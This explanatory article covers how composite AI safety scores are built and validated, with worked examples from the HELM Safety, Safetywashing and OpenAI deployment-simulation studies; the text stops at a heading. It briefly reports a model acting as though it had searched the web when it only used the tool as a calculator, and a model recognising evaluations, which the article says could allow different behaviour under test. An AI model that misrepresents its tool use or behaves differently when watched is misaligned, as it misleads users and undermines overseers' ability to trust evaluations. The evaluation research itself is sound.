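# Weighting or removing weakly valid tests in a composite AI safety score

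## What a composite safety score is and what it means for a test to be valid

A composite safety score is one number that a tester computes from the results of several tests of an AI model, called component tests, usually as a weighted average. One component test might consist of a few hundred requests for dangerous help, and another of questions that invite a prejudiced answer. Readers take the score as a measure of some target property beyond the tests themselves, such as how rarely the model causes a given kind of harm once people are using it. Some component tests may have only a weak link to that property, or a link that nobody has checked. A tester who suspects this of a test can give it less weight or remove it, and either step can change which models score highest.

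Composite scores are much older than AI safety. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to ranking countries on things like competitiveness, lays out ten steps, from defining what to measure to presenting the results, and arithmetic is only a small part of them.

### From test results to one number

The builder starts with raw results, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. These have to point the same way. If one test reports how often attacks succeed (lower is better) and another reports accuracy (higher is better), the builder flips one of them. They also need a common scale. One method squeezes every result into the range from 0 to 1. Another, standardisation, subtracts the average of all the models and divides by the standard deviation, so that a result of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average model. Then each result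 gets a weight, and the builder adds up:

$$C_i = w_1 z_{i1} + w_2 z_{i2} + \dots + w_K z_{iK}$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is the result of model $i$ on test $k$, and the $K$ weights sum to 1.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines five public benchmarks into a composite score. BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt harmful requests. The suite's first version uses 321 HarmBench prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful behaviour. AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attacks by people who set out to make a model misbehave. XSTest mixes 450 safe and unsafe prompts to catch models that refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer. BBQ is scored on correct answers. For the other four, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B grade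 each reply, and the suite averages their grades. All five scores run from 0 to 1, with higher meaning less risk, and the composite is their plain average.

Each benchmark has a nominal weight of one fifth. But in an average of 0-to-1 scores, a test on which every model scores about the same hardly affects the ranking, whatever its weight. Standardising the scores would instead make tiny gaps on an easy test count as much as wide gaps on a hard one.

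Index builders have long disagreed about whether to combine indicators into a single score. The OECD handbook describes aggregators, who think such a score captures something real and attracts the attention of the press and policy makers, and non-aggregators, who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. Builders of safety scores tend to accept much of the non-aggregators' argument. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of AI agents with physical bodies, gives each of its four families of measures a weight of 0.25 as a neutral default, and describes none of its 22 weights as empirically calibrated. Kaiyom and colleagues write that their suite cannot designate a model as safe because it does not cover all risks.

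### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Kane argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that testers validate a proposed interpretation and use of the scores, not the test or the scores themselves. The question "Is HarmBench valid?" therefore has no answer until someone states what a HarmBench score is meant to show, and for which decision. The score needs little evidence to support it as a record of how a model handled those particular prompts, but much more as a forecast of harm after release, and evidence for the first interpretation does not carry over to the second.

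Reliability is different from validity. A test is reliable if its results repeat when someone runs it again, with other items of the same kind or with other judges. Averaging two judges' scores, as HELM Safety does, makes the result more reliable by evening out their random disagreements, but it doesn't correct for anything both judges miss. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that for several safety benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items recover the full score, cutting the cost by 97 to 99 percent. This result concerns precision, and the ten-item version is no more closely related to real harm than the full benchmark.

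Content evidence is one form of evidence for an interpretation, and it concerns whether the test's items sample the property in question. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 examine only predefined, known risks and that just 72 specify which risks they leave out. A model can get a perfect score on a test of predefined risks and still fail on a hazard that no prompt in the test covers.

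Criterion evidence compares test results with a criterion, an outside measurement that stands in for the target property. A tester might take a panel of models, count how often each one misbehaves in real use, and correlate those counts with the models' refusal rates on the test. This correlation is the test's validity coefficient. Yu and colleagues criticize the common practice of treating refusal rates as real-world outcomes. As a partial remedy, they propose estimating exposure by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of self-harm requests and 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic ones. Despite these similar rates, its estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The method uses real data on what users ask for, but it still assumes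 that a model refuses as often in real use as it does on the test, which a criterion study would have to establish.

Tests provide convergent evidence when they agree with other tests of the same property, and discriminant evidence when they do not agree too much with tests of different properties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes eight benchmarks and 192 models, and traces most of the differences between models to three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Agreement among the benchmarks that draw on refusal strictness is convergent evidence. The separate truthfulness factor is discriminant evidence, because a model that refuses often need not be truthful. Neither finding can replace a criterion, since tests may agree closely on something unrelated to harm.

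### An audit of HELM Safety

Stanford publishes the HELM Safety grades for each item, so outsiders can examine the results behind the average. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the version current in June 2026, using the 81 of its 87 models that had complete data. They wanted to test whether the suite measures a single attribute they called "harmful refusal", their own term for a model's tendency to decline dangerous or forbidden requests. They used a definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues that is stricter than Kane's. Under this definition, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

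Four of the five datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, the mean pass rates are between 0.92 and 0.94, so nearly every model passes nearly every item. These tests are saturated. They hardly separate the models in the panel, though they might still separate weaker ones. Stanford AIMS's benchmark database entry *SimpleSafetyTests* also marks that dataset as saturated, based on the same HELM release. HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 0.67, is the only one of the four with enough variation to analyse.

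For HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams. In its one-dimensional form each AI model has a single hidden ability $\theta$, and its chance of passing an item depends on the distance between that ability and the item's difficulty $b$, scaled by how sharply the item discriminates, $a$:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

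If harmful refusal is one attribute, a single $\theta$ per model should be enough. With several dimensions, a model can be strong on one type of item and weak on another. The team hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each version to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones, repeating this five times with different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Assigning a 50% probability to every response scores 0.693, and predicting every response correctly with certainty scores 0.

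| Statistical model of the 398 HarmBench items | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Items differ in difficulty and discrimination (2PL) | 1 | 0.470 |
| Items differ in difficulty only (1PL) | 1 | 0.330 |
| As 2PL, plus a floor under the chance of passing (3PL) | 1 | 0.322 |
| Dimensions found from the data alone | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Direct, contextual and copyright requests kept apart | 3 | 0.258 |
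| Seven harm domains kept apart | 7 | 0.255 |

One-dimensional models predict worse than multidimensional ones in every version, but the 2PL's 0.470 exaggerates the gap. The 2PL contains the 1PL as a special case yet predicts much worse, which suggests a problem with the fitting more than anything about refusal. It is fairer to compare the best one-dimensional model, at 0.322, with the three-dimensional model, at 0.258. The first gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72 percent (a geometric mean) and the second about 77 percent. The difference is modest, but it appeared in all five splits.

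Copyright items account for much of the evidence that HarmBench measures more than one dimension. These items make up a quarter of the benchmark and ask a model to reproduce protected text, which depends largely on what the model memorised in training. The copyright factor correlates at 0.451 with direct requests and at 0.603 with requests set inside a longer scenario, while those two correlate with each other at 0.785. When the team removed the copyright items, the two-dimensional model still did better than the one-dimensional model, by 0.278 to 0.293. The team interprets this as some leftover structure and does not claim two distinct attributes. That caution seems right, since the one-dimensional model in this comparison was again a 2PL.

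A second check compared 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models matched on overall refusal ability. Thirteen items still gave different results for the two companies, which should not happen if the items measure a single attribute. Matching the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests reduced that number to one. This is consistent with the single score mixing different behaviours, but the narrower matching uses the items being tested, so it could have hidden real differences between the companies. The panel is also limited because models from the same developer are closely related, and the grades carry the biases of the two language models that assigned them.

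The audit is evidence against reading a higher score as more of a single trait called refusal. It does not rule out using the score as a rougher ranking of overall safety, which Stewart and colleagues accept may be enough for some purposes. The audit contains no outside criterion, so it gives no validity coefficient for any of the five benchmarks. The suite is now more useful as a worked example than as a ranking, because HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, and the latest dated model in the audit is a GPT-5.1 release from November 2025.

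### Signs of one property, or parts of it

Whether it is a defect for a composite to measure several dimensions depends on the kind of composite the builder intended. In a reflective composite, every component test reflects one shared property, just as several thermometers in a room all respond to the same temperature. An example is a set of three refusal tests that all reflect one disposition to refuse. The tests should correlate, and one that doesn't correlate with the others is suspect.

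In a formative composite, the tests together make up the property. The OECD handbook uses the example of the Technology Achievement Index, which adds up patents, internet access, electricity, years of schooling and more. A country may have plenty of electricity and few patents, but it still makes sense to count both. Similarly, a model's readiness to help with a chemical weapon may have little to do with its readiness to write harassing messages, but both belong in an account of how dangerous it is. HELM Safety as a whole looks formative, since its builders picked benchmarks with distinct risks to widen the coverage. The interpretation that failed in the audit was a reflective one. A formative composite cannot be valid under Borsboom's definition, because no single attribute underlies it, but it can be valid under Kane's if the claim is modest enough.

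A weak correlation with the criterion means different things in reflective and formative composites. In a reflective composite, the tests can substitute for one another, so a test with a low validity coefficient is a poor indicator, and reducing its weight or removing it loses little beyond some precision. In a formative composite, the coefficient may be low because the hazard rarely appears in the criterion. Attempts to build chemical weapons are rare in ordinary chat logs, so an excellent test for them could still correlate with nothing in the logs. A test's weight in a formative composite must also reflect how much the harm matters, which a correlation cannot measure, and removing the test narrows the range of hazards that the score covers.

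### The two rules and the baseline

In the baseline, the builder standardises the $K$ component tests and gives each the same weight, $1/K$. Equal weights require no criterion and no estimates.

Validity weights make each test count in proportion to its estimated validity coefficient $r_k$, so $w_k = r_k / (r_1 + \dots + r_K)$. The criterion must be scored in the same direction as the tests, with higher meaning safer. The builder must also decide beforehand what to do with a negative estimate, because a negative weight would reward models for failing a safety test.

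The significance rule keeps a test only if its correlation with the criterion is statistically significant, usually at the 5 percent level. At that level, a correlation passes if one at least as strong, in either direction, would occur in no more than 5 percent of model panels of the same size when the true correlation is zero. Passing therefore depends on the number of models as well as the strength of the correlation, and model panels are small. The tests that pass are weighted equally, and the others get no weight.

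In an invented example, 30 models take three tests whose estimated validity coefficients are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. With 30 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the third test's coefficient is not significant. One model scores half a standard deviation above average on the first two tests and two standard deviations below average on the third.

| Rule | Weights | The model's composite score |
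|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Validity weights | 0.55, 0.36, 0.09 | +0.27 |
| Significance rule | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | +0.50 |

The same results put the model below average under equal weights and well above average under the significance rule. Equal weights understate the model's safety if the third test is noise, but the significance rule hides the most important evidence about the model if that test is the only one for a grave hazard.

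A third option is to leave the weak test out of the sum and report its result beside the score. The composite in the example would still be +0.50, but a reader would see the −2 next to it. *EmbodiedGovBench* is also designed to report separate scores beside the composite, but it keeps every dimension in the composite. It recommends recomputing the rankings under at least three sets of weights to flag any systems that change rank.

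## How a test's link to the target property is estimated

To estimate a validity coefficient, a tester needs a criterion, a panel of models that have taken the component tests, and an interval showing how far chance alone could have moved the result. The arithmetic is easy, but a criterion is hard to find. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) write in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated.

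### From criterion to coefficient

The criterion might be the rate at which reviewers find misbehaviour in logged conversations, or the number of confirmed incidents per million sessions. The tester should fix the criterion's definition and time window before seeing any test results, because someone who chooses a criterion afterwards will tend to pick one that agrees with the tests. Both measurements also have to use the same model version, system prompt and filters.

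For $n$ models with test scores $x_i$ and criterion values $y_i$, the validity coefficient is the ordinary correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Benchmark researchers often prefer Spearman's version, which applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so that one extreme model can't dominate the result.

The standard error of a correlation $r$ is about $(1 - r^2)/\sqrt{n - 1}$, where $n$ is the sample size. To get a 95% confidence interval, statisticians usually convert $r$ to $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and convert both results back, which keeps the limits between −1 and 1.

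| Estimated coefficient | Standard error, 20 models | 95% interval, 20 models | Standard error, 100 models | 95% interval, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | −0.44 to 0.44 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | −0.16 to 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.46 to 0.71 |

With 20 models, an estimated correlation of 0.3 is consistent with both a useless test and a very good one. Halving the error takes about four times as many models, and the criterion must be measured for each of them.

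### A study with a criterion from real use

OpenAI has logs of real conversations, which outside testers usually lack. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. To forecast a new model's behaviour, the team took conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader labelled each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The same grader labelled real replies from after the release, and the rates of misbehaviour in those real replies served as the criterion.

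The team compared this simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which are closer to an ordinary component test. These tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards. In 13 cases, one model replaced another and the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent), which is close to chance. Across all 27 changes, including smaller ones, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

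Half of the misses by Challenging Prompts come from the extremism prompts, on which all four models had a failure rate of 0.0 percent. The test therefore showed no change in three cases where the real rate of extremist content changed by a factor of 2.5 or more, and Williams and colleagues count each of those ties as a miss. Without the extremism cases, the simulation gets 9 of 10 right and Challenging Prompts gets 7 of 10, a much smaller gap on a very small sample.

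The published rates also give a rough validity coefficient for a single test. On the hate prompts, the four models in order of release gave unsafe replies 11.7, 15.9, 2.1 and 5.7 percent of the time. In real use, they produced hateful content at rates of 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0 per 100,000 replies. The two rates rose or fell together from each release to the next, but their correlation across the four models is only 0.22, because GPT-5.4 had about half of GPT-5's rate on the test and more than three times its rate in use. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.94 to 0.98, so these four models, all from one series, are not enough to establish whether the test is valid.

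Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, on a log scale, between the simulation's predicted rates and the real ones. This is not a validity coefficient, because it is calculated across 60 pairings of a misbehaviour category with a deployment. Much of the correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are rare. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rates in the study's tables correlate with the real rates at about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the prediction for GPT-5.4, without any test, gives a correlation of about 0.87.

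That near-tie is consistent with the study's least favorable result. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 outcomes, the team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The team had also predicted that the simulation would beat rate forecasts built from Challenging Prompts, and it did (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

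The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 produced 35.2, a 21-fold error. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

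Even this criterion covers only part of real use. It leaves out enterprise and API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and it counts only failures the grader detects. It also doesn't help much with rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Outsiders can run the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, but the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Outsiders would also still need someone to give them the real rates.

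The study also points to a reason test results may not carry over to real use. The team had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own behaviour into evaluations and ordinary use. It labelled as evaluations at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations, but only 5.4 percent of those from real conversations. A model that can tell the two apart could behave differently in each, though this result doesn't show that it does.

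### Noise, narrow panels and related models

Measurement noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Let $\rho_x$ be the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the differences between models that would repeat on a rerun, and $\rho_y$ the reliability of the criterion. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as 0.38. The correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This widens the confidence interval by the same factor and can produce impossible values above 1 when the reliabilities are poorly estimated. Someone building a composite should correct only for noise in the criterion. The composite will include the test's noise, so correcting for that noise would overstate the test's precision.

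Criteria from real use can be very noisy. If the true rate is 1 per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 200,000 contains two cases on average, but any one sample could easily contain none or four. The rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

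A panel of similar models lowers the correlation too. If the standard deviation of the test scores in the panel is a fraction $u$ of the standard deviation among all models of interest, the panel will show

$$r_{\text{panel}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.35 when the standard deviation of test scores in the panel is half that in the full population of models. The tester can correct for this with the standard range-restriction formula, provided that the relation is a straight line with even scatter and that the panel is narrow because models were selected on their test scores. A panel that is too broad can mislead in the opposite direction. If it mixes tiny models with frontier systems, it may show a high correlation that doesn't help a buyer compare three similar models on a shortlist.

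No formula can correct the correlation for a saturated test, like the three in HELM Safety, because the remaining differences between models are mostly noise. Where every model gets the same score, as on OpenAI's extremism prompts, the correlation is undefined. Desai and colleagues, who ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, screened for saturation by dropping the four benchmarks on which the gap between the best model and the median one was less than 5 percent of the scale. A low correlation from a saturated test is not evidence about how the test would perform on a panel of weaker models.

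Models from one developer share training data and safety methods, and often a common ancestor, so ten of them don't amount to ten independent observations. The usual standard error is then too small. For equal groups of $m$ related models, a rough effective panel size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho_g \rho_e}$$

Here $\rho_g$ is the correlation between the test scores of models in the same group, and $\rho_e$ is the corresponding correlation for the part of the criterion that the test does not predict. If both are 0.7, thirty models in six groups of five provide about as much information as ten independent models.

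Desai and colleagues use a cluster bootstrap to deal with this. Their 53 models belong to 31 families. They draw whole families at random, with replacement, recompute the correlation each time, and take the interval from the spread of the results. Resampling gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it can't correct a misleading estimate. Suppose one developer's models refuse a lot and also happen to serve cautious business customers. Refusal will then correlate with low misbehaviour across developers, even if it doesn't predict misbehaviour among any single developer's models. A tester with enough models can check this by computing the correlation within each developer's models.

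### General capability as a common cause

Capable models do well on most tests, including many labeled as safety tests. If they also misbehave less in real use, a test can correlate with the criterion merely because both vary with capability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many safety benchmarks have this problem. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark results that varies most across models, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer.

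| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation, used as a test of alignment) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | −0.37 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's own opinion) | −0.67 |

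Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability, which would let a developer present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. The models they tested are now old, and the individual figures may have changed. They also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

A tester who has a capability score $g$ for each model can remove its influence with a partial correlation:

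$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xg}^2)(1 - r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose a test correlates with capability at 0.82, as ETHICS did, and the criterion correlates with capability at 0.6. If the test and the criterion correlate at 0.5, their partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.02, so the test adds almost nothing to what capability already predicts. The adjustment can also show that a test is useful when its raw correlation would have led a builder to discard it. A jailbreak test that correlates with capability at −0.43 and with the same criterion at only 0.1 has a partial correlation with the criterion of about 0.5.

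Whether to adjust for capability depends on what the composite is meant to measure. If it is meant to forecast how often a model will misbehave, capability is a legitimate predictor, and part of its effect may be real, since a more capable model can make fewer accidental errors. If it is meant to measure safety work beyond general progress, the partial correlation is the relevant one, but it is noisier, and a panel of 20 models will rarely be enough to estimate it precisely.

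Desai and colleagues tested whether accuracy on BBQ, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks or with other bias benchmarks. Its average absolute correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was higher by 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, which makes it hard to tell what BBQ accuracy measures. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a commercial model.

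This finding is uncertain because Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability, which could raise scores on both BBQ and the reasoning benchmarks. The bias benchmarks also correlate so weakly with one another that BBQ could easily correlate more strongly with some other group. Still, the procedure doesn't relabel every benchmark. OR-Bench's test for needless refusals correlated far more strongly with other tests of needless refusal than with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

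### Shared scoring methods

A test and its criterion can also correlate because the same judge graded both. Suppose the judge's quirks account for a share $s$ of the variance between models on each measure and are unrelated to everything else. If the true correlation is $r$, the observed correlation is $r(1 - s) + s$. With $s = 0.2$, a true correlation of 0 appears as 0.2, and a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.44. OpenAI's study used one grader for both the simulated and the real replies, which makes their rates comparable but puts the same grading errors in both.

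A benchmark's scoring format seems to affect how it ranks models. Desai and colleagues examined what makes two of their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks rank models alike. A shared format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge) was a stronger predictor than a shared concept, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between language-model judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. However, nearly all the benchmarks with a language-model judge are refusal benchmarks, so format and concept overlap heavily and the coefficients may not separate their effects well. The clearest evidence for format is a single multiple-choice refusal test, which grouped with the other multiple-choice benchmarks and not with the other refusal tests.

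A judge can also make the scores depend partly on capability. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five benchmark suites on 26 small models with at most 4 billion parameters. On four of the suites, a reply earned 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was safe and 0.5 if it was ambiguous or irrelevant. Ambiguous labels dominated, and were more common for less fluent replies and more complex prompts. A model that produces gibberish therefore gets half a point per prompt without showing any caution. The rankings changed considerably when the team treated ambiguous replies differently. Larger models write more fluently, so the effect on them may be smaller. For a validity study, the practical remedy is to use different judges for the test and the criterion, or to have people label a sample of the criterion data.

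### What remains without a criterion

Most builders of a composite have no criterion to validate their tests against, but they can still check whether tests with the same label agree. Desai and colleagues grouped safety benchmarks under refusal, safety detection or bias, and found that model rankings from benchmarks in the same group often had correlations near zero or negative. Capability benchmarks with a common label agreed consistently. The pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

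A builder therefore can't assume that one bias test can replace another. The disagreement isn't enough to tell which of the two is valid, if either is. Desai and colleagues don't take it as a sign that the tests were poorly built, since a concept like bias may have many separate parts. Even strong agreement wouldn't establish validity, because it could come from the models' capability or from both tests using the same judge.

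In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for a safety score when there are no labelled answers to compare it with. They tried the checks on SimpleAudit, their own tool, in which one language model (the auditor) questions the model under test and another (the judge) grades the conversation. The trial used eight Norwegian-language scenarios on safety and law.

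The first check is whether the score reflects a known difference between models. The team compared ordinary models with copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse. With the more capable auditors and judges, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than one of the altered copy was between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the setup.

Next, the tester varies the model under test, the auditor and the judge to see which affects the score most. The model under test accounted for 0.52 of the variance, the auditor for 0.28 and the judge for 0.25. These are partial shares, each computed with the other two factors set aside, so they can add up to more than 1. The choice of auditor needs particular care because, when the team used GPT-5, the safe models' scores fell so low that the differences between them collapsed.

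The third check is stability. For ordinary models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, and the score from nine runs differed by only 0.9. The second figure is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because nine of the ten runs are in both averages, so the gap should be about one ninth of the single-run gap for any tool. If single runs scatter by around 10 points, a ten-run average has a standard error of about 3 points, still small enough to detect large differences between models.

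Gautam and colleagues state that passing all three checks does not establish that a score reflects safety in real use. Passing shows that the score responds more to the model's behaviour than to the apparatus, and a test that fails can be dropped before anyone looks for a criterion. But a sound test of privacy leaks or biased advice might also fail, because the altered copies it has to separate from the originals differ mainly in refusal. The procedure also uses no criterion, so it produces no validity coefficients that a builder could use to weight tests.

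## Weighting tests by their validity

A builder who has a validity coefficient for each component test can give the more valid tests more weight. How much this helps depends on how much the tests overlap and how much error the estimated coefficients contain.

### The validity of a composite

A composite has its own validity coefficient, which is the correlation between the composite score and the criterion. The builder can calculate it from the coefficients of the single tests and the correlations among them. Let $w$ be the list of weights, $c$ the list of validity coefficients, and $R$ the table of correlations between every pair of tests, with 1s on the diagonal. For standardised tests,

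$$\rho_C = \frac{w'c}{\sqrt{w'Rw}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k R_{jk}}}$$

The numerator adds up each test's weighted link to the criterion. The denominator is the standard deviation of the composite, which grows when the tests overlap. Doubling every weight leaves the result unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

At the best weights, no small shift of weight from one test to another can raise $\rho_C$. This requires $Rw$ to be proportional to $c$, so the best weights are proportional to $R^{-1}c$. They give a validity of $\sqrt{c'R^{-1}c}$ and are the coefficients of a multiple regression of the criterion on the tests.

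If the tests are uncorrelated, $R^{-1}c$ equals $c$, so validity weights are the best weights. With correlated tests, the best weights differ from the validity weights because they depend on what each test adds to the others, which a validity coefficient doesn't measure. The exceptions are special patterns, such as equal validities combined with equal correlations between all pairs.

Four invented tests, A, B, C and D, have true validity coefficients of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If they are uncorrelated, weighting them by validity gives a composite validity of $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01} = 0.79$, and weighting them equally gives $1.4/\sqrt{4} = 0.70$. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, both figures fall, because the tests partly repeat one another.

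| Weights | Validity, tests uncorrelated | Validity, every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Validity weights | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Best weights | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Best weights with none below zero | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Test A alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the correlated tests, A alone beats both the equal-weight composite and the validity-weighted one. Adding weaker tests helps only if they provide enough new information to make up for reducing A's weight.

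### Negative weights

The best weights for the correlated tests are 0.64 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.04 for C and −0.36 for D. D has a positive validity coefficient, so models that do well on it tend to be slightly safer. But among models with the same results on A, B and C, those that do better on D tend to do worse on the criterion. In the example, a correlation between the tests of just over about 0.09 is enough to make D's best weight negative.

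Statisticians call this suppression. Suppose all four tests partly measure a model's general readiness to refuse, which has little to do with harm in real use, and D measures almost nothing else. A high score on D then suggests that part of the model's high score on A comes from refusing everything that looks odd. Subtracting some of D removes that part. For example, suppose a test with a validity of 0.6 correlates at 0.5 with a second test that has no validity. Subtracting half of the second test's score from the first raises the validity from 0.60 to 0.69.

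A negative weight like this is hard to justify in a safety score. If D consists of requests for help with a nerve agent and two models have identical results on A, B and C, the model that helps would get the higher score. The weight describes how models in the panel happen to differ, and a developer who trained a model to fail D would gain points without making it any safer. The weight is also hard to estimate. With 20 models, the standard error of D's coefficient is about 0.24, so an estimate of −0.36 would not reliably show that the coefficient is negative.

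The builder can instead forbid negative weights. In the example, the best permitted weights are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B, and zero for C and D. The resulting score has a validity of 0.61, barely above that of A alone. Alternatively, the builder can add a test of needless refusals, which gives models points for answering harmless questions. With a positive weight, this test penalises indiscriminate refusal, much as the negative weight on D did, without rewarding dangerous behaviour.

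### Weights estimated from a small panel

These figures assume that the builder knows the true coefficients. In practice the weights come from a model panel, and each estimate carries the standard error described in the previous section. For uncorrelated tests with standard errors $s_k$, the average true validity of a composite with estimated validity weights is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_k c_k^2}{\sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2 + \sum_k s_k^2}}$$

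With 20 models, the squared standard errors of the four tests add up to about 0.154, so estimated validity weights give $0.62/\sqrt{0.774} = 0.70$. Equal weights also give 0.70 and require no estimation. With 100 models, estimated validity weights give about 0.77, close to the maximum of 0.79.

A panel of 20 models can, by chance, give validity estimates that are misleading but plausible. Suppose each estimate is off by one standard error, too low for tests A and C and too high for B and D. The estimates are then 0.45 for A, 0.59 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.33 for D. B appears to be the best test, and D appears far better than C. A composite weighted by these estimates has a true validity of 0.69.

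Related models make the errors larger. If thirty models from a few developers contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the formula gives about 0.64, clearly worse than equal weights.

The number of models needed also depends on how much the tests differ in validity. In the example, A's validity is six times D's, and estimated validity weights overtake equal weights at around 20 models. If the true coefficients were instead 0.40, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, with the same average, perfectly known validity weights would give a composite validity of 0.704, compared with 0.700 for equal weights. Estimated weights would give about 0.61 with 20 models and 0.68 with 100, and would match equal weights only at roughly 600.

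### The case for equal weights

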